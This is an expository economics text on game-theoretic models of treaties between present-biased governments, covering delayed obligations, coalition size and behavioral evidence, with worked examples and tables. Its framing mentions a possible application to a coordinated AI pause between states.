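# Treaties between present-biased states: delayed obligations, coalition size, ratification and compliance, with application to an AI pause

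## What is a present-biased state, and what is a delayed obligation?

Under many treaties, a state's costly duties begin only after it signs, whether in a stated year, some time after the treaty takes effect, or when a particular event occurs. By then a different government may hold office, and even the same government may no longer think the cost worth bearing. Economists use game theory to study why governments sign such treaties, how many states join, and whether they comply when the duty falls due. Some of this work assumes that governments are present-biased, meaning that they give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, beyond any steady discounting of the future. The theory comes from work on emissions, wetlands and public debt in environmental and fiscal economics. It may also be relevant to proposals for a coordinated AI pause, an agreement between states to halt or slow development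 of the most capable AI systems at the same time.

Suppose a measure costs a government 10 in the period when it acts and yields 12 one period later. A government that weighs all periods equally gains 2 whenever it acts. Now suppose the government multiplies all future costs and benefits by 0.75, however distant they are. If it acts now, the cost counts as 10 and the benefit as 9, so the measure is worth -1. If it plans to act next period, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, so they count as 7.5 and 9, and the plan is worth 1.5. The government therefore prefers to act next period. When that period comes, the cost is immediate and the measure is again worth -1, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

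Economists call this a preference reversal, and they first studied it in individuals. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, give the example of a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Nearly everyone would choose the seven hours if asked in February, but on the morning of April 1 most people would put the work off until April 15.

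The standard way to write such preferences down is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a name that comes from Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*. The decision-maker gives successive periods the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. If u₀ is the net benefit now, u₁ the net benefit next period, and so on, the value of the whole stream today is

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

The long-run factor δ is the ordinary discount factor between any two successive future periods. The short-run factor β is the weight on the whole future relative to now. When β is 1 there is no present bias, and lower values mean more of it. In the example, β is 0.75 and δ is 1. Today, the state weights period 2 relative to period 1 by δ, but once period 1 arrives it uses βδ. This difference causes the reversal. If β is 1, the two weights are equal, however small δ is.

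Present bias therefore differs from short-sightedness. *Endogenous Present-Biasedness and Policy Implementation* (Furusawa and Lai, 2005) explains that a merely myopic government discounts the future more steeply than its citizens do, but consistently, so it either acts at once or never wants to act. The 10-and-12 measure shows the difference.

| Government | Value if it acts now | Value today of a plan to act next period |
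|---|---|---|
| Patient (β = 1, δ = 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Myopic (β = 1, δ = 0.75) | -1 | -0.75 |
| Present-biased (β = 0.75, δ = 1) | -1 | 1.5 |

A myopic government and a present-biased government both decline to act today, so their current behavior alone doesn't distinguish them. The difference is that only the present-biased government sincerely wants the measure to happen later.

A sophisticated government foresees that its successors will be present-biased too, while a naive one does not. (A "successor" is whoever decides next period, even if it is the same cabinet a year on.) In the example, the naive government leaves the measure for next period and believes it will then go ahead, because the plan is worth 1.5 to it now. Its successor reasons the same way, so the measure never happens. The sophisticated government also declines to act, since acting now is still worth -1, but it knows that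 its successor will decline too. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that only the sophisticated have any reason to want their own later choices restricted, which is why the distinction matters for treaties. They think real people are partly sophisticated and partly naive, since people join savings clubs to restrict their own choices but still underestimate how far they will stray from their plans. Nothing suggests that governments are any less mixed.

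With foresight, governments can sometimes get a measure done without any outside commitment, depending on its cost. Furusawa and Lai consider a project with a one-off cost and a benefit of 1 in every period from then on, which each in a series of sophisticated governments may carry out or leave to the next. With β at 0.75 and δ at 0.9, their formulas imply that citizens, who have no present bias, want any project that costs less than 10, while governments carry out at once only those that cost up to about 3.1. Between 3.1 and 7.75, each government would rather leave the project to a successor but prefers acting to waiting too long, so the project goes ahead after a finite delay, which may be zero. Above 7.75, no government gains by acting itself. An indivisible project then never happens, and if governments can do it piece by piece, they may do a little each period without ever finishing.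 The 10-and-12 measure is in this last group. Any government that carried it out would lose by doing so, so knowing that no other government will act does not give it a reason to act.

### Why a state might behave this way

Psychologists found present bias in laboratory animals and later in people, but a state is not a person, so its present bias needs a separate explanation. The most developed one is that elections can make a state present-biased even if no individual in it is weak-willed.

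Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, starts from a party that discounts the future in the ordinary way. The party values a dollar of public budget at 1 when it is out of office, and at 1 + Δ when it is in office, because it can then steer the dollar to projects it favours. Δ is large where the parties want very different things. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, note that one can also read it as a measure of corruption. The party holds office today for certain, and expects to hold it in any given future period with probability p. A dollar spent today therefore costs it 1 + Δ. A dollar spent in a future period costs it, on average, p(1 + Δ) + (1 - p), which comes to 1 + pΔ. The short-run factor is the ratio of the two:

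β = (1 + pΔ) / (1 + Δ).

If an incumbent has an even chance of holding office later (p = 0.5) and values a dollar twice as much in office as out of it (Δ = 1), β is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

This account also applies to the opening example. Suppose the measure costs 10 budget dollars and frees 12 a period later. A budget dollar is worth 2 to the governing party today and 1.5 in expectation in any later period. Acting now therefore costs the party 20 and brings it 18, a loss of 2, while a plan to act next period costs 15 and brings 18, a gain of 3. Dividing by 2 converts these values to today's budget dollars and gives -1 and 1.5, as before. Whichever party is in office next period will again face a loss of 2 from acting immediately. In Harstad's model, the later benefit is a public good that the party enjoys whether or not it is in office, and a good worth 18 to the party gives the same figures.

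If p is 1, β is 1, because a ruler certain to stay has no present bias from this source. If Δ is 0, β is also 1, because parties that agree on how to spend money do not mind who spends it. Present bias of this kind therefore requires both possible turnover and disagreement, and it is stronger when turnover is frequent and polarisation is sharp. On this account, a secure autocracy should be less present-biased than a contested democracy. This prediction can be tested, but the evidence on real governments belongs with the treaty record. Naivety is also less plausible here than in a person, because a party can foresee the reversal by noticing that the next government will like spending money too, without understanding any flaw in its own character.

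The β-and-δ form depends on p being the same for every future period, but incumbents usually have an edge. Furusawa and Lai let the governing party win each election with a fixed probability, and assume that a party gives social welfare less weight when it is out of office. With an even chance at every election, the weights are exactly quasi-hyperbolic. If instead the incumbent wins four times in five, welfare counts half as much out of office, and δ is 1, the weights on the next three periods are 0.9, 0.84 and about 0.80, and they keep falling towards 0.75. The extra discount on the future remains, but it builds up gradually. For this government, the 10-and-12 measure is worth 0.8 if it acts now and 1.08 if it waits a period, so it would still rather wait, but it would no longer prefer inaction to acting at once. Results that use a single β therefore fit best where the incumbent's chance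 of winning the next election is roughly even.

A state's present bias may also have sources other than turnover. The people who govern may be present-biased themselves, as Harstad and Kessler observe, and so may the people who elect them. In the model in *Government Policy with Time Inconsistent Voters* (Bisin, Lizzeri and Yariv, 2015), voters with self-control problems try to protect their savings by putting them in assets that are hard to sell. They later want to undo this commitment, and the government lets them do so by running up public debt.

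A government can also acquire a present bias by averaging the preferences of citizens who have none. Suppose one citizen does not discount at all and another halves the value of each successive period. The average weights they give to successive periods, starting now, are 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. These fall by a quarter, then a sixth, then a tenth, so a government that used them would be most impatient about the wait from now to the next period, although each citizen is consistent over time. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that if people discount at different rates, any efficient method of combining their preferences that does not follow just one person's must be inconsistent over time. Adding up their utilities must produce present bias. In their laboratory experiments, three quarters of the subjects who chose on behalf of a group showed present bias, and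 fewer than 2 percent were consistent over time.

The oldest source of present bias is limited concern for later generations. *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (Phelps and Pollak, 1968) introduced the weights, with generations as the periods. Each generation applies the same extra discount to all later generations, on top of the steady discount for distance in time, so it wants the next generation to save more for posterity than that generation will choose to. The paper reserves the term "perfect altruism" for the case without the extra discount, which is β = 1 in the present notation.

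These accounts all lead to something like the same weights, and applied work often takes β as given without choosing between them. Bergmann and Moretti (2026) state in *Trading budget deficits for public investment* that their β stands in for uncertain re-election, the combining of different preferences, and common-pool problems, in which parts of a government draw on a shared budget without each bearing the full cost. The choice of account matters more when the question is which states are biased and what would change their bias. For example, a constitutional reform that lengthened terms of office might raise β if turnover causes the bias, but would do nothing if the bias comes from averaging over citizens.

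### How long is "one period"?

The models divide time into "now" and "later" and leave the length of "now" open. Furusawa and Lai set one period equal to one term of office, which suits the turnover account because p matters only when office can change hands. For Phelps and Pollak, a period is a generation. A finance ministry that plans by the budget year might treat next year's spending as "later". Climate treaties suggest a period of five years, the length of the commitment periods in both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad 2020) tries to explain this regularity.

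The length of a period changes how strong a given β is. In *Instantaneous Gratification*, Harris and Laibson express the bias as the gap between a short-run discount rate of -ln(βδ) per period and a long-run rate of -ln δ. If β is 0.75 and δ is 1, the short-run rate is about 29 percent per period and the long-run rate is zero. That is a severe bias if the period is a budget year, but over a four-year term it comes to about 7 percent a year.

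The length of a period also determines which treaty duties count as delayed. Consider a duty that starts two years after signature. If a period is a budget year, the duty lies in the future and the signing government discounts its burden. If a period is a four-year term that has just begun, the same duty falls in the present and the signing government bears the burden itself. The time left in the term matters too. A duty two years away falls within the current term for a government in its first year, but in the next term for a government six months from an election. Bergmann and Moretti likewise expect a government's bias to vary as the end of a legislative term approaches. The results on treaty size and compliance all depend on the length of a period, so a claim that a delay is "long enough" means little until that length is specified.

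### When a treaty duty begins

A delayed obligation is a treaty duty that starts to bind at a set time or event after signature. Governments first negotiate a text, and those that accept it sign. Signing ordinarily shows that a state intends to join but does not yet bind it to the treaty's main duties. Each state then ratifies the treaty, which means it formally consents to be bound, usually after approval at home. In the United States, this approval takes two thirds of the senators voting. Harstad treats ratification as a separate decision because the body that ratifies may find the treaty more burdensome than the negotiators did. The treaty enters into force when a condition in its text is met, often a minimum number of ratifications, and then binds the states that have ratified it. The first date of obligation, when a state must begin the burdensome action the treaty requires, may come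 later still.

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, but it did not enter into force until February 2005, and its first commitment period for emissions began in 2008. The United States signed the protocol but, as Harstad and Kessler note, never ratified it.

Formal models simplify this process. In Harstad and Kessler's model, signature, ratification and entry into force are a single act by a single government, and a state that signs in one period is permanently bound from the next. This keeps the algebra short, but it leaves out the interval in which a second decision-maker, closer to the date when the obligation falls due, reviews the treaty.

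The width of that interval depends on how the treaty sets its start date. Kyoto used calendar dates. With a fixed date, everyone who signs knows when the cost will fall, but the date gets closer while ratification is pending, and a legislature that takes long enough will be voting on a cost that has become immediate. A treaty can instead count from entry into force. The 1997 Mine Ban Convention gives each member four years to destroy its stockpiled mines, starting when the convention enters into force for that member. Slow ratification then postpones the duty without shortening the four-year delay, but the signing government does not know what year the duty will fall due.

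Other duties take effect only after a trigger event. NATO members, for example, must assist an ally after an armed attack. The signing government does not know when or whether the event will occur, and someone has to decide whether it has occurred. A trigger can also come early. Suppose the 10-and-12 measure falls due on an event that will happen either in the current period or in the next. The duty is worth -1 to the present government in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so it is worth having only if the chance of an immediate trigger is below 60 percent.

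## Why would a present-biased government sign a treaty that binds later?

A government that wants its successors to act, and expects them not to, has a reason to bind them. In the 10-and-12 example, a plan to act next period is worth 1.5 to today's government, but the next government will drop the plan unless doing so would bring serious consequences. A treaty can create such consequences, because other states may respond to a broken promise. Harstad and Kessler modelled this idea in a 2024 working paper, published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2025. Their model covers many states, but one is enough to show the motive for signing. Suppose for now that successors keep the promise.

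### What a government wants from its successors

In the model, emissions add to a stock of pollution. In each period the government chooses an effort a, which is how far it cuts emissions below the level it would choose if pollution were harmless. This effort costs (b/2)a², so the next unit of effort costs ba, and b sets how steeply that cost rises with effort.

One unit of effort keeps γ units of pollution out of the state's own stock from the next period on, and ε units out of the stock of every other state. Each unit in the stock does harm worth c per period, and a share s of the stock survives from one period to the next. Over its life, a unit of pollution therefore does harm of C = c + δsc + δ²s²c + … = c/(1 − δs). The same algebra works for conservation, where effort adds to a stock of something good, such as healthy wetland.

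A government acting alone compares the cost of its next unit of effort, ba, with the harm that this unit prevents at home, γδC. (The δ is there because the harm begins one period later.) It stops where the two are equal, at an effort of

γδC/b.

This is business as usual, meaning what each state does without a treaty. The formula omits the spillover ε because the government ignores harm to other states.

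The calculation changes for later periods. A dollar that a successor spends on effort counts only β today, because the governing party may be out of office by then. Pollution hurts the party whether it governs or not, so the harm keeps its full weight. Seen from today, the next unit of a successor's effort costs βba and still prevents γδC of harm, and the discounting by δ is the same on both sides. Today's government therefore wants every successor to choose

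γδC/(βb).

Suppose b is 1 and γδC is 10. The government chooses an effort of 10 for itself, but it wants 12.5 from each successor if β is 0.8, and 20 if β is 0.5. Each successor will also choose 10 for itself and want more from the governments after it. This gap between what a government wants from its successors and what they choose exists even if ε is zero, so a state can want a treaty on a problem it shares with no one.

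### A treaty that asks the same of everyone

The motive is clearest in a fixed-mandate convention, a treaty that requires the same of each member however many join. In Harstad and Kessler's version, a neutral arbitrator proposes that every member permanently raise its effort by a fraction α above business as usual, starting in the period after it signs. States can join at any time. A government that joins does not make any other state do more, so its only gain from signing is the effect on its own successors.

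With the numbers above, the convention has the following value to the signing government for each later period, before discounting by δ.

| Increase in effort (α) | Extra cost of effort | Extra cost counted at β = 0.8 | Harm prevented at home | Net value if β = 0.8 | Net value if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 28.1 | 22.5 | 25 | 2.5 | -3.1 |
| 0.50 | 62.5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | -12.5 |
| 0.60 | 78 | 62.4 | 60 | -2.4 | -18 |

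A government without present bias loses from any increase, because business as usual is already what it wants from its successors. Nobody joins. With present bias, the net value is proportional to α[1 − β(1 + α/2)], which is positive for small increases and falls to zero at

α = 2(1 − β)/β.

That limit is 0.5 when β is 0.8 and 2 when β is 0.5, so a government with the stronger bias would accept a tripling of effort. The signer's preferred increase is half the limit, (1 − β)/β, which brings its successors' effort exactly to γδC/(βb). If all states are alike, they are all willing to join, but only if the increase is within the limit. If they differ, the most present-biased join. The formula implies that a state joins when its β is at most 2/(2 + α), so a convention that asks for 50 percent more effort attracts states whose β is 0.8 or lower.

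An arbitrator who cares about total effort will ask for the limit rather than the favourite. At the limit, no government gains from binding its own successors, but each gains from the others' extra effort if ε is above zero. Whether the limit reaches the joint optimum, the level that is best for all n states together, depends on the spillover ratio ε/γ, which is the harm a state's action does to each other state divided by the harm it does to itself. Harstad and Kessler's formulas for the joint optimum and for the limit on α imply that it does when β is no higher than 1 − (n − 1)ε/γ. (Their working paper prints a more generous threshold, which follows only if one leaves β out of the joint optimum.) With ten states and a ratio of 0.05, β has to be 0.55 or lower. For a purely global problem, where the ratio is 1, no fixed-mandate convention reaches the joint optimum. The motive to bind one's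 successors can therefore be enough to solve a mostly domestic problem, but only part of a problem that mostly harms other states.

Harstad and Kessler's main example is the Ramsar Convention on wetlands. By their count, it came into force in 1975 with 23 signatories and now has 172 members. To join, a state must list at least one wetland in its own territory, and it must then manage its listed sites. The convention's list now has more than 2,400 sites, covering over 2.5 million square kilometres. Their other example, the Inter-American Convention for the Protection and Conservation of Sea Turtles, took effect in 2001 with 11 members and now has 16. Members promise to protect or restore habitat and to act against the capture of turtles and the trade in their eggs. In the standard theory of treaty size, a state joins because the other members then do more on its behalf. The duties in these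 two conventions hardly change when a new member joins, so that theory does not explain why states join them.

The examples fit the model, but other explanations fit them too. Ramsar offers its members support and resources, as Harstad and Kessler mention. Joining also requires a government to list only one wetland, which can be a site it would have protected anyway. The government lists the site when it joins, so only the site's later management is a delayed obligation. A better test would compare how listed and unlisted wetlands fare after a change of government.

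### When the motive shrinks or disappears

One of Harstad and Kessler's two conditions for their result is that the duty must start later. If it starts at once, the signing government bears part of the cost immediately and gives it full weight, so fewer states will join.

How much the delay matters depends on the kind of duty. For a permanent duty, the current period is only one of many, so an immediate start lowers the largest acceptable increase only modestly, from 0.5 to about 0.44 if β is 0.8 and δ is 0.9. For a duty that a state carries out once, such as the 10-and-12 measure, an immediate start turns a gain of 1.5 into a loss of 1. The delay is therefore critical for one-off duties and for permanent ones whose cost comes mostly at the beginning, but less so for a burden spread evenly over decades.

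The other condition is that the government has no good way to bind its successors at home. If it had one, it would fix their effort at γδC/(βb) by itself, and a fixed-mandate convention would add nothing. In the model, no state would then join at any positive α.

Domestic commitment does not obviously fail, since governments do write constitutions and set up independent agencies. Harstad and Kessler's argument concerns a government that relies on a threat that if anyone breaks the plan, all later governments will abandon it. But after a breach, the next government would prefer to restart the plan, and it needs nobody's consent to do so. A government that foresees the restart loses nothing by breaking the plan. Under a treaty, the other members have to agree to a restart, and they can refuse or demand something in return. Harstad and Kessler say only that domestic commitments of this kind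 "might not be" proof against renegotiation. They also cite a 1999 study by Staiger and Tabellini, who found that the rules of the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, helped the US government make trade policy commitments that it could not have made otherwise.

The argument does not apply to every domestic device, because a court that enforces a constitutional limit can also refuse a restart. States with strong courts and agencies should therefore gain less from this use of treaties than states where each new government can undo what the last one did.

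A government may also want to bind its successors because it disagrees with them. Harstad and Kessler note that a "green" government that fears a "brown" successor reasons much like a present-biased one. But a green government without present bias would accept a duty that starts today, whereas a present-biased government may sign only if the duty starts later.

### How long a delay would negotiators choose?

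Harstad (2025) concludes that treaties best exploit a state's commitment problem when negotiators bargain over future decisions rather than present ones. He does not say how far ahead those decisions should be, but in the model one period is enough, because β applies equally to every period after the current one.

Suppose β is 0.75 again, but δ falls from 1 to 0.95, so that each period of delay lowers the value of later payoffs. Today's government then values the 10-and-12 measure at about -1.45 if it falls due now and 1.00 if it falls due next period. The value is 0.95 after a delay of two periods and 0.81 after five. The first period of delay removes the whole effect of present bias, and each further period only reduces the value through δ. If δ is exactly 1, the government doesn't care which later period the treaty names.

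A start date that is slightly too early makes the treaty worthless to the signer, while one that is a period too late reduces its value by only 5 percent. Signatories may be at different points in their electoral cycles, and a government whose current term includes the start date will resist. If terms last four years, a start date four years away falls in a later term for every signatory. A government close to an election may lose a little through discounting at δ, but the treaty gains signatories.

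The result depends on β being the same for all later periods, but the previous section showed that an incumbent's electoral advantage spreads the bias over several periods. For the government in that section that wins four elections in five, the value of the 10-and-12 measure keeps rising as its start is delayed. If δ is 0.95, however, the best delay is four periods. Incumbents who expect to win the next election but are unsure about later ones may push for longer delays than the simple model predicts, because they expect to still be in office when an early obligation takes effect.

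Negotiators also delay obligations for ordinary reasons, such as the time it takes to build equipment or change a law, so a long delay in a treaty is weak evidence of present bias.

### Bargaining when the payoffs come at different times

Present bias changes the outcome of a negotiation only when the deal mixes immediate and delayed payoffs. If the parties make a deal today and all its costs and benefits come later, β multiplies them all equally and drops out of the comparison. Two present-biased governments that bargain today over who does how much from the next term onwards will therefore bargain as two governments without present bias would. Present bias also makes no difference to a take-it-or-leave-it offer if all the payoffs are immediate.

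Treaties usually mix immediate and later payoffs, because concluding a treaty itself takes effort. Suppose signing takes 1 unit of political effort today and the duty brings a net benefit of 2 units next period, with β at 0.75 and δ at 1. Signing now is worth -1 + 1.5, or 0.5. Signing next period, with the duty starting a period later, is worth 0.75 × (-1 + 2), or 0.75. The government would sign today if this were its last chance, but it prefers to sign next period, when its successor will face the same comparison. A naive government can keep postponing indefinitely. A sophisticated one signs at once if it expects that not signing now would lead to a long enough delay. A closing date for signature helps both by removing the option to wait.

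Immediate rewards work in the opposite direction. A government may gain praise or aid worth 1 on the day it signs and expect a net loss of 1.2 from the treaty later. With β at 0.75, the later loss counts as 0.9, so the government signs, although it would refuse without present bias. This case does not arise in Harstad and Kessler's model, where signing brings no immediate payoff.

Timing also affects how much a reluctant government must be paid to join. If joining imposes an immediate cost of 3 and the government's β is 0.75, the other side must pay it 3 today or promise it 4 next period. If the cost is also moved to the next period, a promise of 3 for that period is enough.

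### Who wants the duty to bind?

Harstad and Kessler's account depends entirely on foresight. A sophisticated government signs because it knows that its successors would otherwise not act. In the 10-and-12 example, it expects to gain nothing without the treaty and 1.5 with it, so it would give up anything less than 1.5 to make the obligation binding. It therefore has reason to ask for inspections, penalties and a difficult exit.

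A naive government expects its successor to carry out the plan with or without a treaty, so the treaty seems to add nothing at home. It will still sign if signing brings any side benefit, such as a promise from another state, because it is promising something it already expects to happen. It will not make concessions to get enforcement, because it sees no need for any. It may even prefer a text with an easy exit, which seems to have no downside and leaves room for surprises.

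The two governments can sign the same treaty, so their positions on monitoring and withdrawal distinguish them better than the number of signatures does. A partly naive government is harder to identify because it asks for some enforcement but underestimates how much its successors will need.

A fully naive government stays out of a fixed-mandate convention if joining has even a small drawback, because it expects its successors to behave well without being bound. Ramsar's growth can therefore support the commitment explanation only if many of its members had some foresight.

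### Evidence from people who commit to save or give later

Researchers can't randomly assign start dates to treaties, but economists have run field experiments on people who commit to sacrifices in advance. In the best-known scheme, *Save More Tomorrow* (Thaler and Benartzi 2004), employees agree to put part of their future pay rises into retirement savings. In the first trial, 78 percent of employees offered the plan joined, and 80 percent of the joiners were still in it after the fourth pay rise. Their average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent over 40 months.

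Later estimates of a related policy are much lower. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examines plans that automatically raise each employee's saving rate unless the employee opts out. Across 21 such plans, only 43 percent of employees accepted the increase on the first date, 36 percent on the second and 29 percent on the third. An earlier study had put acceptance at about 85 percent, but its data mostly showed only whether people had opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues estimate that automatic increases raise long-run saving by just 0.2 percent of income. Most of the increases would have happened anyway, many employees change jobs and start again at the lowest rate, and people who leave a firm cash out 42 percent of their balances.

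The estimate of 0.2 percent comes from two firms, and acceptance is higher elsewhere, at about 60 percent in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. When Choi and colleagues assume Vanguard's rates and count every additional increase as a real gain, their estimate rises to 0.9 percent of income. The employees they studied got the increase by default, whereas Thaler and Benartzi's had chosen it, so the two groups differ. Even so, the decline from 43 to 29 percent is what present bias would predict where leaving is easy. In the United Kingdom, by contrast, opt-outs did not rise significantly as the minimum pension contribution went from 2 to 8 percent of income. Employees who opted out also lost their employer's contribution, which had grown from 1 to 3 percent. The comparison suggests that a delayed duty holds better when leaving it means losing what others contribute.

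How an organiser presents the delay also matters. In *Save More Today or Tomorrow*, Reiff, Dai and colleagues ran a field experiment with 5,196 people and found that offering a side-by-side choice between saving now and saving later reduced retirement saving. In their laboratory studies, people took this choice as a sign that saving was not urgent. They thought it more urgent when the experimenters offered the later date only after people had declined to save now. One of the original Save More Tomorrow trials had used this order. If officials and voters react the same way, a treaty that offers several start dates could attract less effort than one with a single date.

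Reminders alone do little. Freeman and Skimmyhorn (2025), in *Save more tomorrow, today*, found that when the US Department of Defense emailed service members ahead of scheduled pay rises, participation among those not yet saving rose by about 1 percentage point. The rate without the emails was 1.25 percent, so the effect was large in relative terms, but nearly all of them still did not participate.

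Charitable giving is closer to a treaty on a shared problem, because much of the benefit goes to others. In *Give more tomorrow*, Breman (2011) asked a charity's monthly donors to raise their contributions immediately, in one month or in two months. Donors agreed to larger increases when the start was later, and the effect lasted. In one experiment with 1,134 donors, mean donations were 32 percent higher among those asked to start in two months than among those asked to start immediately.

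Other experiments do not reliably reproduce this result. *Intertemporal Prosocial Choice* (Islam 2022) combined 11 studies of delayed giving and cooperation. Delay raised generosity by 0.22 standard deviations on average, but only four studies found a significant increase, while six found no significant effect and one found a decrease. On Islam's common scale, Breman's effect is only 0.04 standard deviations and is not significant. The delays ranged from two days to a year, and their length did not explain the differences between studies. This is consistent with a quasi-hyperbolic model, in which length should matter little once the cost is no longer immediate, but also with delay having no effect at all.

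Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2016), in *Time-Inconsistent Charitable Giving*, tested whether a promise to give later has to be binding to increase giving. They asked students to give 5 dollars to a charity that gives cash to poor households in East Africa. Of the students asked to give immediately, 30.9 percent did, compared with 45.3 percent of those who made a binding decision on whether to give a week later. When students could pledge and then confirm or cancel a week later, more than 65 percent pledged, but over 45 percent of the pledgers backed out, so the charity received about as many gifts as when students were asked to give immediately.

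But present bias may not explain the extra gifts. In a second experiment, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia let people choose whether to lock in their advance decision. Of those who agreed to give later but refused to give now, 65 percent preferred to stay free to change their minds. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia argue that these people disliked saying no, and that a delayed gift let them avoid doing so while postponing the cost. A government might sign a delayed treaty for the same reason, to avoid the embarrassment of refusing at a summit. Unlike the sophisticated government in Harstad and Kessler's model, it would want the duty to be easy to escape.

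## How many states will join?

In a fixed-mandate convention, a member's duty doesn't depend on who else has joined, so identical states either all sign or all stay out. In many negotiations over a shared problem, however, each government accepts a heavier duty in return for heavier duties elsewhere. Members of a deep treaty each do what is best for all members together, so their duties grow with membership. The size of a deep treaty is harder to predict because each new member raises both the benefits of the treaty and the burden of belonging to it.

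### The participation game

The standard model has two stages. First, all states decide simultaneously whether to join. Then the members choose the efforts that maximise their combined payoff, while each outsider maximises its own.

A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces both conditions to a 1983 study of price cartels. A firm outside a cartel benefits from the high price without restricting its own output, much as a state outside a climate treaty benefits from the cleaner air.

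A key assumption is that a state considering leaving expects the other members to stay and adjust their efforts to the smaller membership.

### Why the standard answer is three

In the previous section's example, a unit of effort prevents harm worth 10 at home, effort costs half its square, and business as usual is an effort of 10. Suppose the problem is purely global, so that each unit also prevents harm worth 10 in every other state, and no government is present-biased. A treaty with m members then requires an effort of 10m from each. If one member leaves, its effort returns to 10 and each remaining member's effort falls by 10. The table compares staying in the treaty with leaving it, per period.

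| Members | Effort of each | Extra cost of own effort | Harm prevented at home by own extra effort | Value of the others' response | Net gain from belonging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 30 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 750 | 300 | 300 | -150 |
| 5 | 50 | 1,200 | 400 | 400 | -400 |

The benefits of belonging grow in proportion to the number of other members, but the cost grows with the square of effort. The two are equal at three members, and at least one state leaves any larger coalition. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, points out that a coalition of two is also stable, because a third state is indifferent about joining, and that having no treaty is stable too, because a state that joins alone has nobody to coordinate with. The limit stays at three if effort becomes less costly or pollution more harmful, because these changes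 scale the costs and benefits of belonging equally.

Hoel, Carraro and Siniscalco, and Barrett reached results of this kind between 1992 and 1994. These results imply that treaties achieve little. If ten states face the problem in the table, their efforts total 100 without a treaty, 160 with a three-member treaty, and 1,000 at the joint optimum.

Real treaties are much larger. Thirty-seven states accepted emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol, and nearly every state joined the Paris Agreement. Economists call this mismatch the paradox of international agreements. Member counts exaggerate it somewhat. Harstad and Kessler note that Kyoto gave Eastern European members very lax targets and developing countries no binding ones, and that Canada ratified the protocol but later withdrew. Even so, well over three states had real duties.

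### What present bias adds

Harstad and Kessler extend the game to present-biased governments. Members sign today, their duties start next period, and nobody can break the treaty.

To see how the limit changes, let r stand for the spillover ratio ε/γ, and measure effort so that business as usual is 1 and a unit of effort prevents harm worth 1 at home. A treaty with m members asks each of them for an effort of (1 + (m − 1)r)/β. The sum in brackets counts the harm to all members, and the division by β reflects each government's wish that its successors do more. A government that weighs up membership compares one cost with two benefits:

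- Its successors' effort rises from 1 to (1 + (m − 1)r)/β. It counts the extra cost as β/2 times the increase in effort squared.
- The extra effort prevents harm at home equal to the increase in effort.
- Each of the other m − 1 members does r/β more than it would if this state stayed out, and each unit of that is worth r.

Subtracting the cost from the benefits and multiplying by 2β leaves

(1 − β)² + (m − 1)(3 − m)r².

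The state belongs willingly as long as this is not negative. The term (1 − β)² is the gain from binding one's own successors, and it does not depend on how many others join. The other term is the standard free-riding calculation, which is zero at three members and increasingly negative beyond that. If β is 1, only the free-riding term remains and the limit is three whatever the spillover ratio. If β is below 1, the gain from self-commitment can pay for some of the loss from a larger membership. Solving for m gives

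m ≤ 2 + √(1 + (1 − β)²/(ε/γ)²).

Harstad and Kessler's working paper gives a different formula, with 1 − β² in place of (1 − β)², and Harstad repeats it in his chapter on the politics of global public goods. The proof is correct until its last lines, where an algebraic slip turns β² − 2β into −β². The resulting formula has the same general shape but overstates the size of coalitions.

| Spillover ratio | Limit if β = 1 | Limit if β = 0.8 | As printed | Limit if β = 0.5 | As printed |
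|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 6 | 14 | 12 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A direct check confirms the lower figures. With a ratio of 0.1, a β of 0.8 and the earlier table's numbers, an eight-member treaty requires an effort of 21.25 from each state. The government counts the extra cost as 140.6, but membership brings it only 121.3, so it would leave. In a four-member treaty, it counts the extra cost as 65.6 and membership brings it 66.3, so it would stay.

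When β is below 1, the only stable coalition size is normally the largest whole number within the limit, because an outsider would gain by joining any smaller coalition.

Present bias therefore enlarges coalitions when the problem is largely domestic, but in this model it adds no member when the problem is purely global. A fourth member brings a free-riding loss of 3r², which is 3 if r = 1, while the gain from self-commitment is always less than 1. The loss exceeds the gain at every β if r is above about 0.58. At r = 0.5, a fourth member joins only if β is below about 0.13. For small r, the limit on coalition size is roughly 2 + (1 − β)/r, so halving r adds about as many members as doubling 1 − β.

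When present bias does bring in more members, they do little for one another. In the four-member treaty, each state makes an effort of 16.25, but its government would have wanted 12.5 from its successors even if no other state existed. As the spillover ratio approaches zero, every state is willing to join, because the treaty becomes simply a way for each government to commit its own successors. In a purely global problem, present bias increases the effort each member promises but does not add members. With a β of 0.8, the three members each promise an effort of 37.5 instead of 30.

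### A shallow treaty with many members

A treaty can also attract members by requiring less of them. Harstad and Kessler claim in their introduction that there is always a shallow but broad agreement that leaves every state better off than a deep but narrow one. Their working paper does not prove this separately, but one way to test it is to use the fixed-mandate convention.

The claim holds easily for ten states with a β of 0.8 and a spillover ratio of 0.1. Under the deep treaty, each of the four members gains 15.6 per period over business as usual, by its government's own valuation, and each of the six outsiders gains 25. Under a convention that raises every state's effort by 50 percent, the most these governments will accept, each of the ten gains 45.

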